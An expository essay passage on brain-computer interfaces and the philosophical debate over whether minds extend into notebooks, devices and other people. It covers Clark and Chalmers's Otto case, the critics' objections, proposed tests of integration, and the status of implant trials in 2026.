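# Brain-computer interfaces and how far a mind can extend into machines and assistants

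## The question, and what a brain-computer interface does

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into commands or words, or stimulates the brain, without using the muscles. Engineers have developed BCIs mainly for people with paralysis and other neurological disorders. BCIs also bear on a philosophical dispute about where a mind ends. Some philosophers hold that a notebook, a computer or another person can be part of someone's mind, while others hold that these only cause or aid thinking that goes on in the brain.

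A man who cannot speak writes a reply on a screen. Software predicts the rest of each word, and often the next word, and supplies about half of the text. An assistant who has worked with him for years sees where the reply is going and finishes it, and he signals that it is acceptable. Whose thinking produced the reply? He began it and approved it, but some of the words came from predictions based on other people's writing and some from the assistant. The physicist Stephen Hawking, who spoke through a computer and relied on assistants and students, lived with a version of this arrangement for decades.

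### Four claims about a device

People who disagree about such a case are often answering different questions, because they tend to confuse four claims about the device. The most modest is that the device is a tool that puts the results of the man's thinking on a screen, much as a pen would put them on paper. Embedded cognition is the claim that thinking depends heavily on outside things but happens only inside the organism. On this view, the software may well change what the man thinks by making some words quick and others slow, but all of the thinking still happens in him. Extended cognition is the claim that things outside the body can be literal parts of a person's thinking or beliefs, and the version about beliefs is called the extended mind thesis. Distributed cognition studies a group and its instruments as one system that does cognitive work, regardless of whose mind is involved.

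Suppose a couple are adding up last year's spending at the kitchen table. One reads out the bills, and the other adds them on paper, carrying digits from column to column. If the paper is only a tool, it is a convenient place to put the answers. On the embedded view, the adding happens in one person's head, but it goes a column at a time because the paper holds the carried digits and spares the memory. On the extended view, writing a digit down and reading it again is a step in the adding, just as holding it in mind would be. Researchers who study distributed cognition consider the couple, the bills and the paper together, and ask how figures pass between them, where errors creep in and who catches them. Their description could be right whether or not anyone's mind extends beyond the skull.

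In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) give long multiplication with pen and paper as an example, along with rearranging Scrabble tiles to find a word. They count the rearranging as part of the player's thought rather than action. Robert Rupert, a persistent critic, defines extended cognition strictly in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), requiring that a person's cognitive states contain pieces of the environment as parts. A defender of embedded cognition denies that they do but can accept nearly everything else, including that people often reason badly without external aids. According to *Cognitive Systems and the Extended Mind*, Metapsychology's review of Rupert's later book, he thinks an orthodox theory, which places cognition inside the individual, can accommodate whatever is attractive in the more radical one. On the other side, Wilson and Clark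 devote a section of *How to Situate Cognition* to whether cognition is extended or "only embedded".

The distributed description is much less contentious. Rupert (2014), in *Distributed Cognition and Extended Mind Theory*, treats it as a fact that intelligent behaviour emerges from many interacting elements, some of them at a distance from where the behaviour occurs. Whether those elements belong to anyone's mind and who deserves the credit are separate questions. Chalmers keeps them apart in *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness* when he describes how the 1998 article was written. He had found two early drafts, one by Clark with Chalmers's handwritten comments all over it, and the other with Chalmers's revisions and Clark's comments. He calls the writing a case of distributed and extended cognition, spread over two people, notes on paper and computer files, but adds that Clark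 set it going and bears primary responsibility for it. The paralysed man and his assistant could describe the writing of their sentence in the same way, and even if they agreed completely on who supplied which words, they would still have to decide whose sentence it was.

### What might extend

At least three things might extend beyond a person's skin: the body and its actions, thinking and memory, and conscious experience. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson imagined himself as a blind man tapping his way along with a stick and asked, "Is my mental system bounded at the handle of the stick?" (quoted in LibreTexts' *The Extended Mind*). Bateson was asking about the mind, but his example is better evidence that the body extends. The stick lengthens the arm, and a practised user attends to the kerb and hardly notices the handle. This doesn't show that any remembering or reasoning happens in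 the stick. Similarly, a robotic arm moved by a BCI might come to feel like the user's own while every decision about where to reach still took place in the brain.

Most of the arguments concern thinking and memory. Clark and Chalmers discuss cognitive processing, such as working out whether a shape will fit a gap, separately from beliefs, such as knowing an address one isn't currently thinking about. A tool might be involved in one but not the other. For example, predictive software might take part in composing a sentence without storing anything its user believes, while a file of personal notes might be a candidate for memory but do no processing.

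Hardly anyone in the debate claims that conscious experience extends into devices such as laptops, which presumably feel nothing. Clark and Chalmers allowed in 1998 that experiences may depend on internal states alone, and Chalmers later wrote that potential cases of extended consciousness are nowhere near as plausible as the cases of extended belief. Both argued that a notebook's lack of consciousness does not by itself disqualify it from being part of a mind, because much ordinary cognition, including memory retrieval, is not conscious either.

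### How a brain-computer interface works

A typical system has three parts, according to Michigan Public's *Click, speak, move* (2025): sensors pick up brain activity, a processing stage interprets it, and an external device carries out the result by moving a cursor or prosthetic hand, or by producing a synthetic voice. The implants now in trials mostly record from brain areas that control movement or speech, where activity indicates that a person is trying to move a limb or say a word. They have no general access to what the person thinks. The first long-term implant, in June 2004, already worked this way. Researchers pressed a grid of electrodes into the motor cortex of a man paralysed by a stabbing, according to Nature (2022). The pathways from his motor cortex to his muscles were gone, but he could still imagine moving, and he learned to move a cursor and control a television. His cognition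 was intact, as it has been for most recipients since. This matters for the philosophical question because a device that restores a person's ability to express finished thoughts does not obviously add anything to their thinking.

Systems differ most visibly in where the electrodes sit. Electrodes on the scalp need no surgery, but the skull blurs the signal, which is the summed activity of very large numbers of cells. Electrodes on the brain's surface pick up smaller patches of tissue. NEO, a Chinese implant for hand movement, records from just outside the brain's outer membrane. The American company Synchron threads a mesh tube carrying electrodes through the jugular vein into a blood vessel of the brain, so surgeons don't have to open the skull. But the electrodes record through the vessel wall and only where a suitable vessel runs, a limit that better AI later in the signal processing can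 hardly make up for, according to Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026). Electrodes that penetrate the cortex get closest to the cells that produce the signal. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, inserts flexible threads with a surgical robot, and the implant made by Paradromics, another American company, records the activity of individual neurons.

The next steps are much the same for all of them. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* (Luo, Liu and Yang, 2026) describes the sequence. The system amplifies the raw signal and filters out noise, then extracts features that carry information about what the user intends, such as the signal's strength at particular frequencies. A decoder, the software that translates recorded brain activity into intended words or movements, maps those features onto a command. The user sees or hears the result and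 can adjust the next attempt.

The decoder learns its mapping from examples. In a typical training session, the user tries to follow a cursor along a known path or say a word shown on a screen, while the system records the accompanying brain activity. A training procedure adjusts the decoder until its output matches the known targets, and after that it can translate new attempts without being given the targets. Speech systems often add a language model, which ranks candidate words by how likely they are to follow the words already decoded. If the recorded activity fits "coat" and "goat" about equally well, the preceding words "she buttoned her" make "coat" more likely. This is a mild form of the prediction in the opening example, because the system uses the brain signal to narrow the options and patterns in English to choose among those that remain.

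All of these systems read from the brain. Others write to it by stimulating tissue with small electric currents, and Neuralink plans a trial of an implant to restore visual perception. A device can also do both. Alexander's *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* describes a stroke patient whose implant, made by the German company Cortec, stimulated his brain to help him recover movement and also let him control a computer. Luo and colleagues separately distinguish assistive BCIs, which stand in for a lost function, from rehabilitative ones, which pair each attempted movement with immediate feedback so that the brain relearns it. If rehabilitation succeeds, the patient can eventually do without the machine, so assistive devices are the more promising candidates for a lasting extension of the mind.

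The difference between reading from the brain and writing to it also has some philosophical importance. People use a notebook only through their eyes and hands. Chalmers suggests that BCIs, to the extent that they bypass perception, are more like an extra circuit wired into the brain than like a notebook. A stimulating implant fits that description well, but a speech implant fits it only partly, because the signal leaves through electrodes but the user learns what the decoder produced by reading a screen or listening to a voice.

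### Human use in late 2026

Human use of implanted BCIs is still small and mostly experimental. Jovanovic, Yusuf and colleagues found only 80 separate participants in a systematic review of 112 studies, almost half of them published since 2020. By November 2026 Neuralink alone reported more than 30. Its *Clinical Trials* lists active trials in which people control a computer and a robotic arm, or produce words, and a planned trial on vision. In late November the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the company to begin LINK, which Neuralink describes as the country's first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI. A pivotal trial is a late-stage trial that could support an application to sell the device. People with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a progressive disease of the nerve cells that control voluntary movement, may be eligible. As Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink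 Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, the implant is still investigational. Paradromics is at an earlier stage with its speech implant, and in October it gained permission to recruit for a feasibility study from anywhere in the United States. Synchron, whose first-generation device went into ten people, paused enrolment in its second-generation trial on 12 November because of how a lead inside the body was performing. Huxiu reports that the company had found no safety hazard and that the FDA had not demanded the pause. China is the exception. Its regulator approved NEO for sale in March 2026, after a trial that Fudan University's *World’s First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) puts at 32 cases. According to China Economic Net's *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (2026), the first commercial operation followed in Shanghai on 13 July, on a patient with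 impaired hand function from a car accident ten years earlier. Approval does not settle long-term safety, and Tu (2026), reviewing the published record, warns against treating any type of implanted BCI as generally safe while cohorts are small and long-term follow-up is incomplete.

### What would count as evidence

Taking the device away to see what its user can no longer do is a weaker test of whether it is part of the user's mind than it seems. Clark and Chalmers point out that competence drops when a person loses an external component, just as it would if they lost part of the brain. But the embedded view predicts the same drop, and so does the view that the device is a tool, since a carpenter also does worse without a saw. It is more useful to observe how the work is divided: who or what settled the content of a sentence, whether the user could have rejected it, and whether the user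 checks the device's output or simply relies on it. It also helps to know whether a person who loses the device loses only a means of expression or some of the thinking as well.

No single kind of study covers all of this. Philosophical argument is needed because no measurement can show that something is part of a mind without an account of what being a part requires. Field studies of group work show in detail how people and instruments share a task. Hawking's case shows how one person worked for many years while able to do almost nothing without technicians, students and machines. Casey Harrell, a man with ALS, has used a speech implant at home for two years, which provides a record of daily use outside the laboratory. Experimenters can measure the sense of agency, which is the experience of causing an action, and the sense of ownership, which is the experience that a limb, device or thought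 is one's own. These feelings can mislead, so they are evidence of how a device seems to its user and only indirect evidence of where the thinking happens. Interviews with implant users cover longer periods of life with a device, and sometimes life after its removal. AI assistants that draft a person's words or ideas make the opening question even harder, because the software may supply the point of a sentence as well as its wording.

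## The argument that minds extend beyond the body, and the objections

The modern debate about extended minds began with an article that Clark and Chalmers published in the journal *Analysis* in 1998. A footnote explains that Clark's name comes first because he believed the central thesis more firmly. Their main examples are a computer game, for extended thinking, and a man who relies on a notebook, for extended belief. Critics have mostly attacked the notebook case, but both arguments depend on a rule that Clark and Chalmers draw from the game example, in which one imagined player has a brain implant.

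### Three ways to turn a shape

In Tetris, the player rotates falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Clark and Chalmers describe three people who must judge whether a shape will fit. The first rotates it in her head. The second can do the same or press a button that rotates the image on the screen, which is faster. The third lives in the future and must choose between imagining the rotation and using a neural implant that performs it as fast as the computer does.

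Clark and Chalmers think the implant case is clearly on a par with turning the shape in one's head. The button case involves the same computation as the implant case, but spread over a person and a computer. Anyone who accepts the implant but rejects the button needs a reason other than the button's location outside the skull, because the dispute is about whether that location matters.

People do use the button this way. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated in 1994 that turning a piece through 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while turning it mentally takes about 1,000. Players often press the button before they know where a piece will go, then look at the turned image to see whether it fits. Kirsh and Maglio call this an epistemic action, meaning one that changes the world to help with a mental task. Putting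 cement into a hole in a dam is different because its only purpose is to fill the hole.

Clark and Chalmers draw a rule from such cases that later writers call the parity principle. If part of the world does a job that we would readily count as thinking "were it done in the head", then that part of the world is part of the thinking. The rule removes location as a reason for saying no, but it doesn't specify what makes a process thinking, so it can't settle whether pressing a button and using an implant both count as thinking or neither does. An opponent can argue that pressing a button isn't thinking, that the implant only does what the button does, and that the implant's rotation therefore isn't thinking either, even though it happens inside the skull.

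Clark and Chalmers also consider the idea that real thinking must be portable. On this view, the mind is the package of abilities a person can bring to any task anywhere, so a calculator left at home is not part of it. They grant that the brain is such a package and worth studying as one. But they imagine people plugging extra memory modules into their brains when needed, and think a module would take part in thinking while it was plugged in. They also recall the old image of the engineer with a slide rule always hanging from his belt. They conclude that portability really requires a resource to be reliably there when a person needs it. The brain itself meets that standard only roughly, since sleep and drink interrupt it.

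### Otto's notebook and Inga's memory

A critic could accept this argument about processing and still hold that beliefs are in the brain. Clark and Chalmers therefore compare two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere to write down what he learns and look up what he needs. He finds the address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street too.

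Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, just as people believe thousands of things that they aren't thinking about. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed it too, before he opened the notebook. In steps, their argument runs as follows:

1. Inga believes that the museum is on 53rd Street even before she recalls the address.
2. She counts as believing it because of what the stored information does. It is there when she needs it and, together with her wish to see the exhibition, it takes her to 53rd Street.
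3. The entry in Otto's notebook does the same for Otto, in every respect that matters to belief.
4. The entry's being outside his body does not matter in itself.
5. So Otto believes that the museum is on 53rd Street before he opens the notebook, and the entry is part of what makes up that belief.

The dispute is mainly over premise 3. Hardly anyone rejects premise 1, because doing so would mean that people believe only what is passing through their minds at the moment. Premise 2 is a form of functionalism, the view that what makes something a particular kind of mental state is what it does, whatever it is made of. Many of the critics accept some version of that view. Premise 4 restates the parity principle, and even hostile critics grant that a mind could in principle have parts outside the body. But whether premise 3 is true depends on what "matters" and on how closely one compares the notebook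 with the memory. Described loosely, they do the same job of storing an address and supplying it on demand. But a psychologist who measured how quickly and accurately Otto and Inga learned a list of addresses would find many differences.

Otto could instead be described as believing only that the museum's address is in his notebook, with no belief about the address itself until he looks. Clark and Chalmers object that this takes "one step too many". They argue that nobody explains Inga's walk by mentioning her beliefs about her own memory, and that the notebook is as constantly present for Otto as memory is for her. They add a Twin Otto, physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards, who once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. He walks to 51st Street, and they say he believes the museum is there, so the two men have different beliefs but identical brains. The example illustrates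 the thesis vividly but gives an opponent no new reason to accept it, because she can say that both men believe the same thing about their notebooks and then read different addresses.

Clark and Chalmers consider several differences between Otto and Inga shallow. Otto can't read his notebook in the shower, but Inga can't consult her memory while she is asleep. His link to the notebook is slow, but a woman with unusual biology might also have a slow link to her memory, and we would still say she knew the address. Otto has to see the entry, but the robot in the film *The Terminator* also recalls information by having it appear in its visual field, and Clark and Chalmers ask why visual recall should count any less as memory. Chalmers later gave perception and action much more importance in drawing the mind's boundary.

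Clark and Chalmers also argue that we ought to use the word "belief" so that it covers Otto, because the wider notion is more unified and more useful in explanation. They say that this is a proposal, not a report of how people use the word. The objection that the result sounds odd therefore does little harm, but it would weaken their argument if the wider notion explained less than the ordinary one.

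### When a notebook holds beliefs

Not everything a person writes down should count as part of their mind, and Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's case. The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant. He can easily retrieve the information in it. He automatically endorses what he reads there. The information is in the notebook because he consciously endorsed it at some time in the past.

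Clark and Chalmers treat these conditions as matters of degree. A man who often says "I don't know" without checking his diary has a weaker claim to believe what is in it than Otto has with his notebook. A guidebook that someone picks up once hardly qualifies. In intermediate cases, there may be no fact about whether the person has the belief. They thought the internet would probably fail several of the conditions for most people, though certain computer files might meet them. Clark has since considered generative AI.

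Clark and Chalmers are least sure about requiring that a belief was consciously endorsed in the past. People might acquire ordinary beliefs through subliminal perception without ever having endorsed them, and it would be odd to ask more of a notebook than of a brain. In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, Rupert turns this doubt into a dilemma. If we drop the requirement, we get the absurd result that a man with a telephone and a directory service already believes the number of every listed subscriber, because the operator is always available, easy to reach and trusted. If we keep it, what enters the extended mind depends on a conscious act inside the organism, which gives the organism's boundary the importance that the extended-mind view denies it.

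Rupert considers further conditions that an external store might have to meet. One is that it was tailored to its user, but a king could order his subjects to compile a personal directory without learning a single number in it. Another is that the user caused the marks to exist, but one keystroke can create an enormous database. Rupert allows that a defender can accept the special role of consciousness, since the thesis only requires that some parts of a belief lie outside the body. But it then seems more natural to say that Otto uses the notebook than that it is part of his belief. He adds that the demand for constancy is too strict even for ordinary memory, since people often fail to think of something they know when it would be relevant.

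### Could another person hold one's beliefs?

Clark and Chalmers see no reason in principle why another person couldn't serve the same function as Otto's notebook. In an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's beliefs might do so for the other. Clark and Chalmers also suggest that a waiter at a favourite restaurant might store a regular's beliefs about his favourite meals, and that a person's secretary, accountant or collaborator might embody some of that person's beliefs. The central requirement is "a high degree of trust, reliance, and accessibility", and the two people are connected mostly through language.

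Clark and Chalmers spend only a paragraph on whether a helper can hold someone else's beliefs, and they leave out a difference that matters when the helper is a skilled colleague. Otto's notebook keeps what he put in it, but a secretary forgets some of what she was told, corrects some of it and finds out things her employer has never heard of. If a belief counts as his only when he has endorsed it in the past, whatever she found out herself is her belief and not yet his, however readily he would accept it. If past endorsement isn't required, he believes things about his own business that nobody has told him. The easiest case is a secretary who keeps his list of appointments exactly as he gave it to her.

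*Why the extended mind is nothing special but is central* goes further, arguing that if minds extend to artefacts when people pursue individual tasks, they extend to other people when the task is collective. This differs from a "group mind", because the people remain separate minds that are jointly directed at something. Rupert deliberately limits his argument to individuals. He thinks that a group may well compute, but that we understand much less about whether a group has mental states at all, so groups are a poor starting point for an argument about where one person's mind ends.

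### Coupling and constitution

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa accuse Clark of inferring that something is part of a thinking process because it is causally connected to that process. They call this mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy, where "coupling" is the causal connection and "constitution" is being some or all of the process. A plant's growth, for example, depends on sunlight from minute to minute, and what the plant does affects how much light it gets, but the sun is not part of the plant. Adams and Aizawa mock the inference by asking why a pencil thought that two and two make four, and answering that it was coupled to a mathematician. Rupert similarly objects that something can help explain an event without being part of it. Understanding Germany's invasion of Poland requires knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy was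 not part of the invasion.

A 2010 collection edited by the philosopher Richard Menary reprints the article by Clark and Chalmers and includes chapters from both sides. In their chapter, Adams and Aizawa complain that Clark has not responded to the charge of fallacy. Clark answers in the next chapter, *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*. He agrees that a pencil doesn't think, but argues that no single neuron thinks either, and nobody concludes from this that neurons are not parts of a thinking system. On his account, coupling is supposed to make an object part of a larger cognitive routine, and the object need not think by itself.

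The charge fits some passages of the 1998 article better than others. When Clark and Chalmers describe a person and an object in two-way interaction as "a cognitive system in its own right", they rely heavily on the interaction, and a reader can fairly ask for further argument. The Otto argument rests instead on what the notebook entry does, not merely on its connection to Otto. Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, likewise deny that the main argument commits the fallacy, though they think the accusation raises a good question about when thinking is spread across a tightly coupled system. They answer that the system as a whole must take responsibility for what its activity means. Aizawa still defends the charge, maintaining in an abstract reproduced in Man Without Qualities' *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited* (2012) that philosophers widely recognise the simplest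 coupling arguments as fallacious and that the literature is still full of them.

Both sides have given some ground. Clark does not claim that causal connection is enough, and the four conditions would be pointless if it were. In *Andy Clark on intrinsic content and extended cognition*, Adams and Aizawa grant that thinking could extend beyond the body, since many theories of mind allow it, and dispute only that it does so in the cases people cite. Their demand for a "mark of the cognitive", an account of what distinguishes thinking from everything else, still stands. Walter (2010), in *Cognitive extension*, uses this demand to challenge the parity principle. He argues that we need such a mark to tell whether an outside process would count as thinking if it were in the head, but that once we have one, we can apply it directly to the outside process and no longer need the principle.

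### Borrowed meaning

In *The bounds of cognition*, Adams and Aizawa (2001) propose, as part of that mark, that cognitive states "must involve intrinsic, non-derived content". The ink in Otto's notebook refers to a street in New York only because English speakers have conventions about letters and numerals, so its content is derived from those conventions. Inga's brain states are about the street without any such convention. If Adams and Aizawa are right, the notebook differs from Inga's memory in a way that matters, and premise 3 is false.

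Clark takes up this objection in *Memento's Revenge*, another chapter in Menary's collection. The title refers to a film about a man who can't form new memories and relies on notes and tattoos. Clark and his critics have argued over two examples. In the first, people sometimes work out how two classes overlap by picturing overlapping circles. Circles stand for classes only by convention, but picturing them is surely thinking. Adams and Aizawa can answer that the brain state represents circles without any convention, and that the convention comes in only when the circles stand for something else. The second example is a Martian whose biological memory stores exact images of printed pages, which it can call up and read later. Clark expects us to count the stored pages as part of the Martian's mind even before it reads them, although their meaning depends on conventions of writing.

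Adams and Aizawa could refuse to call that memory. But they also admit that they don't know how much of a cognitive process must have underived content, and this helps Clark more than the Martian example does. If some parts of the process can have derived content, then Otto's brain and notebook together might meet the condition, because his brain supplies plenty of underived content. The condition would then rule out a notebook that thinks by itself, which nobody has claimed is possible.

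The distinction is real and explains why an entry needs a reader, but it is harder to say why it should decide what belongs to a mind. There is no agreed theory of how brain states come to be about anything, and Adams and Aizawa accept that borrowed and unborrowed content can represent the same thing and differ only in how they come to represent it. A defender of the extended mind can reply that the content guides Otto to 53rd Street regardless of where it came from.

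### The embedded alternative

Rupert's case is more empirical. He treats extended and embedded cognition as rival explanations of the same behaviour, and thinks we should keep the embedded view, which is more conservative, unless the extended view explains more. He reasons that both sides need an account of how organisms use tools, but extended theorists must also assume that minds spread into those tools.

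Most of Rupert's evidence concerns memory. In one standard experiment, people learn pairs of names, such as husbands and wives. They are then told that the couples have divorced and remarried, and have to learn the new pairs. They learn these more slowly than the old ones, because remembering that John was married to Sally interferes with learning that he is now married to Mary. Psychologists call this negative transfer. Rupert asks us to imagine someone who writes both lists in a notebook. She copies down "John, Mary" as easily as she copied "John, Sally", and when asked about John, she looks at the second list and answers correctly the first time.

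He draws a similar contrast using the generation effect, which, unlike interference, is a strength of human memory. In a 1969 experiment by Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower, some people read sentences linking two words, such as "The cow chased the ball", while others made up their own. Those who made up their own later remembered the word pairs much better. Rupert sees no reason to expect this advantage in people who can consult a notebook, since they would find the right answer whoever had composed the sentence. He also points out that someone who tried to follow a conversation by writing everything down and leafing back through the pages could hardly take part in it.

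The notebook results are untested predictions, though they are hard to doubt. Rupert infers that internal memory and notebooks are different kinds of thing for scientific purposes. He thinks a broader kind, "generic memory", which covers any access to information, would explain almost nothing. For example, a man who lives in a library has access to every fact in it, but to explain why he answers some questions quickly and others slowly or not at all, we have to know which facts he remembers and which he must look up.

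Clark replies, in both *Memento's Revenge* and his 2008 book, that critics who argue this way look for similarity at the wrong level. If we met aliens whose memories showed no generation effect, we would not conclude that they remember nothing. He argues that a state counts as a belief because of the broad part it plays in guiding what its owner does, and that the parity principle never required outside processes to match the fine detail of human ones. Rowlands (2009), in *Extended cognition and the mark of the cognitive*, similarly thinks that critics misread the principle when they treat it as a test of how similar outside processes are to inside ones. Some later defenders stopped relying on similarity altogether. In *The Extended Mind: State of the Question*, a review of the twenty years since Clark and Chalmers, Shaun Gallagher describes a "second wave" of theories built on complementarity.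 On these theories, a notebook is valuable because it does what the brain does badly, so its immunity to negative transfer is an advantage.

The reply succeeds against the claim that anything unlike human memory cannot be memory, but it is weaker against Rupert's question about what the extended theory explains. Clark and Chalmers had said that mentioning Otto's acts of looking things up makes the explanation needlessly complex. Rupert answers by comparing Otto, who writes down a list of pairs, with a woman called Sarah, who memorises it. They will perform differently on a test because Otto looks things up, so mentioning that step is informative here. We hardly need to mention it to explain why Otto is walking up 53rd Street.

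Clark (2008) makes a separate argument in *Supersizing the Mind*. A clever thinker "tends to recruit, on the spot, whatever mix of problem-solving resources" gets an acceptable result with the least effort (quoted in Rupert, 2019, *What Is a Cognitive System*). Clark thinks that if the brain doesn't distinguish between internal and external resources, our theories shouldn't either. But something has to recruit those resources, and it seems to be the organism. Clark concedes this when he says that human cognition is centred on the organism even where the organism does not contain all of it. An embedded theorist could accept the first half of that statement. Rupert has since proposed a test for which resources work together regularly enough to form one system.

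A related objection is that Otto's brain always makes the final decision about what he does with the notebook. In *Memento's Revenge* Clark replies that the same standard would limit the mind to only part of the brain. If the frontal lobes turned out to make the final decisions, we would not say that the rest of the brain was just a set of tools they used. This is a good answer to anyone who identifies the mind with whatever is in control, but it doesn't show that the notebook is more like the rest of the brain than like a tool.

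Smart, in *Toward a Mechanistic Account of Extended Cognition*, describes the dispute between extended and embedded cognition as an argumentative stalemate, which seems right in Otto's case. Both sides can predict what he will do, and each side's description is simpler for some purpose. Rupert himself says that empirical research should decide, and that the extended view would deserve acceptance if it led to a flourishing research programme, though in 2004 he was pessimistic that it would.

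### Minds that extend too easily

Rupert's telephone directory is one version of a general worry that, if minds can extend beyond the body, there is no obvious limit to how far they extend. The philosopher Mark Sprevak develops this worry more systematically and directs it at functionalism. He argues that functionalists are committed to extended minds, and to far more of them than Clark and Chalmers wanted.

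Sprevak starts with the idea that attracts many people to functionalism, that creatures built quite differently from us could still have minds. A Martian with green slime for a brain might believe things and feel pain, so functionalists must describe mental states loosely enough to include Martians. Meating of Minds' *The evolutionary implausability of outlandish alien cognition* (2013), a blog post critical of such examples, describes how Sprevak then imagines an alien that stores its memories as ink marks inside its head. If the alien's ink marks count as beliefs, then by the parity principle Otto's do too, since they differ only in being outside his head.

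But the alien need not have written the marks itself, trust them automatically or consult them often. It might have been born with a store of information that it has never used. If that store is part of its mind, then by the same reasoning so is the unopened dictionary on someone's desk. The four conditions would exclude the dictionary, but a functionalist who applies them to notebooks must also apply them to brains, and would then exclude some of the aliens. Sprevak concludes that the modest position of Clark and Chalmers is unstable. Either we accept functionalism and, with it, minds that extend into every library, or we give up extended minds. He takes this extreme extension of the mind as a sign that something is wrong with functionalism.

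Functionalists make claims about what could have a mind, not only about what we might expect to meet, so it is a weak reply that evolution would be unlikely to produce such an alien. Other replies look more promising. *Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians* argues that a functionalist can give a general account of psychological states and still be specific about human belief. Human beliefs might have to stand in certain relations to consciousness or deliberate judgement, while Martians had their own set of interrelated states. A notebook entry could then be neither a human belief nor a Martian one. This keeps functionalism from extending minds too widely, but it may well also imply that Otto's notebook entry is not a belief.

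Wadham, in *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind*, criticises both parties. He argues that Clark relies on common-sense functionalism, which defines belief by the role ordinary people already assume it plays, and that this does not imply that minds extend. Rupert had made a similar point with the sentence "Yesterday I saw my memory of last week's trip to the beach", which sounds wrong because ordinary people don't think of memories as things one can look at. Clark and Chalmers can reply with the Terminator example and their proposal to revise the concept of belief. But if they are revising it, they can't also claim that common sense already supports them.

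In his foreword to the 2008 book, Chalmers thinks the argument needs only a very weak functionalism: if something plays the same part in a person's thinking as a mental state does, we should presume that it is mental unless someone shows a relevant difference beyond its location. One can accept this without accepting that role is all there is to a mind, and the presumption in favour of Otto's notebook can hold even if the dictionary fails. The argument therefore shifts the burden of proof to the critics without proving the conclusion. Adams and Aizawa, Rupert and Sprevak have all tried to meet that burden, and philosophers still dispute which of the differences they cite are relevant.

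### What philosophers believe

In 2020, PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, asked professional philosophers "Extended mind: no or yes?" (*Survey questions*). Of the 952 respondents, 51.26% accepted or leaned towards yes, 37.08% accepted or leaned towards no, and 12.08% gave some other answer (*Survey Results*). Another 179 skipped the question or weren't familiar enough with it. The narrow majority among those who answered is considerable support for a claim that the philosophers who proposed it expected some people to find unpalatable.

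The survey's organisers assigned each of 60 additional questions, including this one, to only a sixth of participants, or about 300 people. The rest of the 952 respondents chose to answer it, and philosophers who volunteer for a question about extended minds may well like the idea more than their colleagues do. The wording also does not distinguish thinking from belief, or whether a mind could extend beyond the body from whether any does. Rupert, Adams and Aizawa all accept that a mind could, so on one reading of the question they could have answered yes.

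## Tests for what is part of a mind, applied to brain implants

Even the critics accept that a mind could have parts outside the body, so both sides need a way to tell which things qualify. The four conditions that Clark and Chalmers drew from Otto's notebook apply to stored beliefs. Later philosophers have proposed tests for thinking in general, and most of these don't require something outside the body to resemble anything in the brain.

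### Four tests

The most detailed proposal, Heersmink's *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems* (2014), describes eight ways a person and an artefact can be more or less closely integrated, but sets no threshold for extended cognition. A pair that ranks high on all eight is a clear case of extended cognition and one that ranks low on all eight is a clear case of embedded cognition, with a large grey area between.

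Information flow ranges from a road sign, which only informs the driver, through a shopping list, which gives back what its owner wrote, to a draft essay, where each new line affects what the writer thinks of next. Reliability concerns access, so a fifty-kilogram compass is no use to a hiker even if it works perfectly. Durability covers how long and how often a person uses the thing. Trust means accepting its information as true, usually without a conscious check, as people do with their own notes. Heersmink contrasts this with an Australian television commercial in which a child at home adds things he wants to the shopping list on a parent's phone. Procedural transparency means using the thing without thinking about how, and informational transparency means easily understanding what it shows. Individualisation is how far the owner has tailored the thing. Transformation includes the changes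 that long use makes in the user, as when a child learns arithmetic on paper and can later do it in her head.

Robert Clowes has suggested that trust and transparency matter most, at least for memory aids. Heersmink declines to rank the dimensions because he thinks people would then overlook the lower-ranked ones, but borderline cases are hard to settle without a ranking. The dimensions also give odd results for the brain. If a man struggles to recall names and has learned not to trust the ones that occur to him, his memory scores low on reliability, trust and transparency, but it is still his memory. This doesn't refute Heersmink, who denies that he is giving necessary or sufficient conditions, but it does mean that a low score can't show that something lies outside a mind.

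In his 2009 book, Rupert defines a person's cognitive system as an integrated set of mechanisms that persists over time and contributes, in overlapping combinations, to a wide range of cognitive tasks. To identify the set, one would estimate how likely each mechanism is to contribute to a task given that another does. Attention, memory and vision all contribute to shopping, arguing and cooking, while a tape measure contributes to few tasks. The test has trouble with narrow abilities. The brain's machinery for recognising faces does little else, but nobody would put it outside the mind. Rupert can answer that this machinery always works together with memory and attention, but the same is true of a tape measure. Rupert uses the test to defend the view that the mind lies within the organism, but many people now use a phone for shopping, arguing and cooking, so the test may count some phones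 as part of the mind.

Palermos (2013), in *Loops, Constitution, and Cognitive Extension*, relies on feedback. He makes continuous mutual interaction both sufficient and necessary: an outside thing is part of a person's thinking if, and only if, the two keep affecting each other as the thinking goes on. To see why this might matter, let x be the state of the person and y the state of the device. A wall clock runs on regardless of who looks at it, so the change in y depends only on y:

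dx/dt = f(x, y), dy/dt = g(y)

One can work out what the clock will do and then treat it as an input to the person. With mutual interaction, the device responds to the person as well:

dx/dt = f(x, y), dy/dt = g(x, y)

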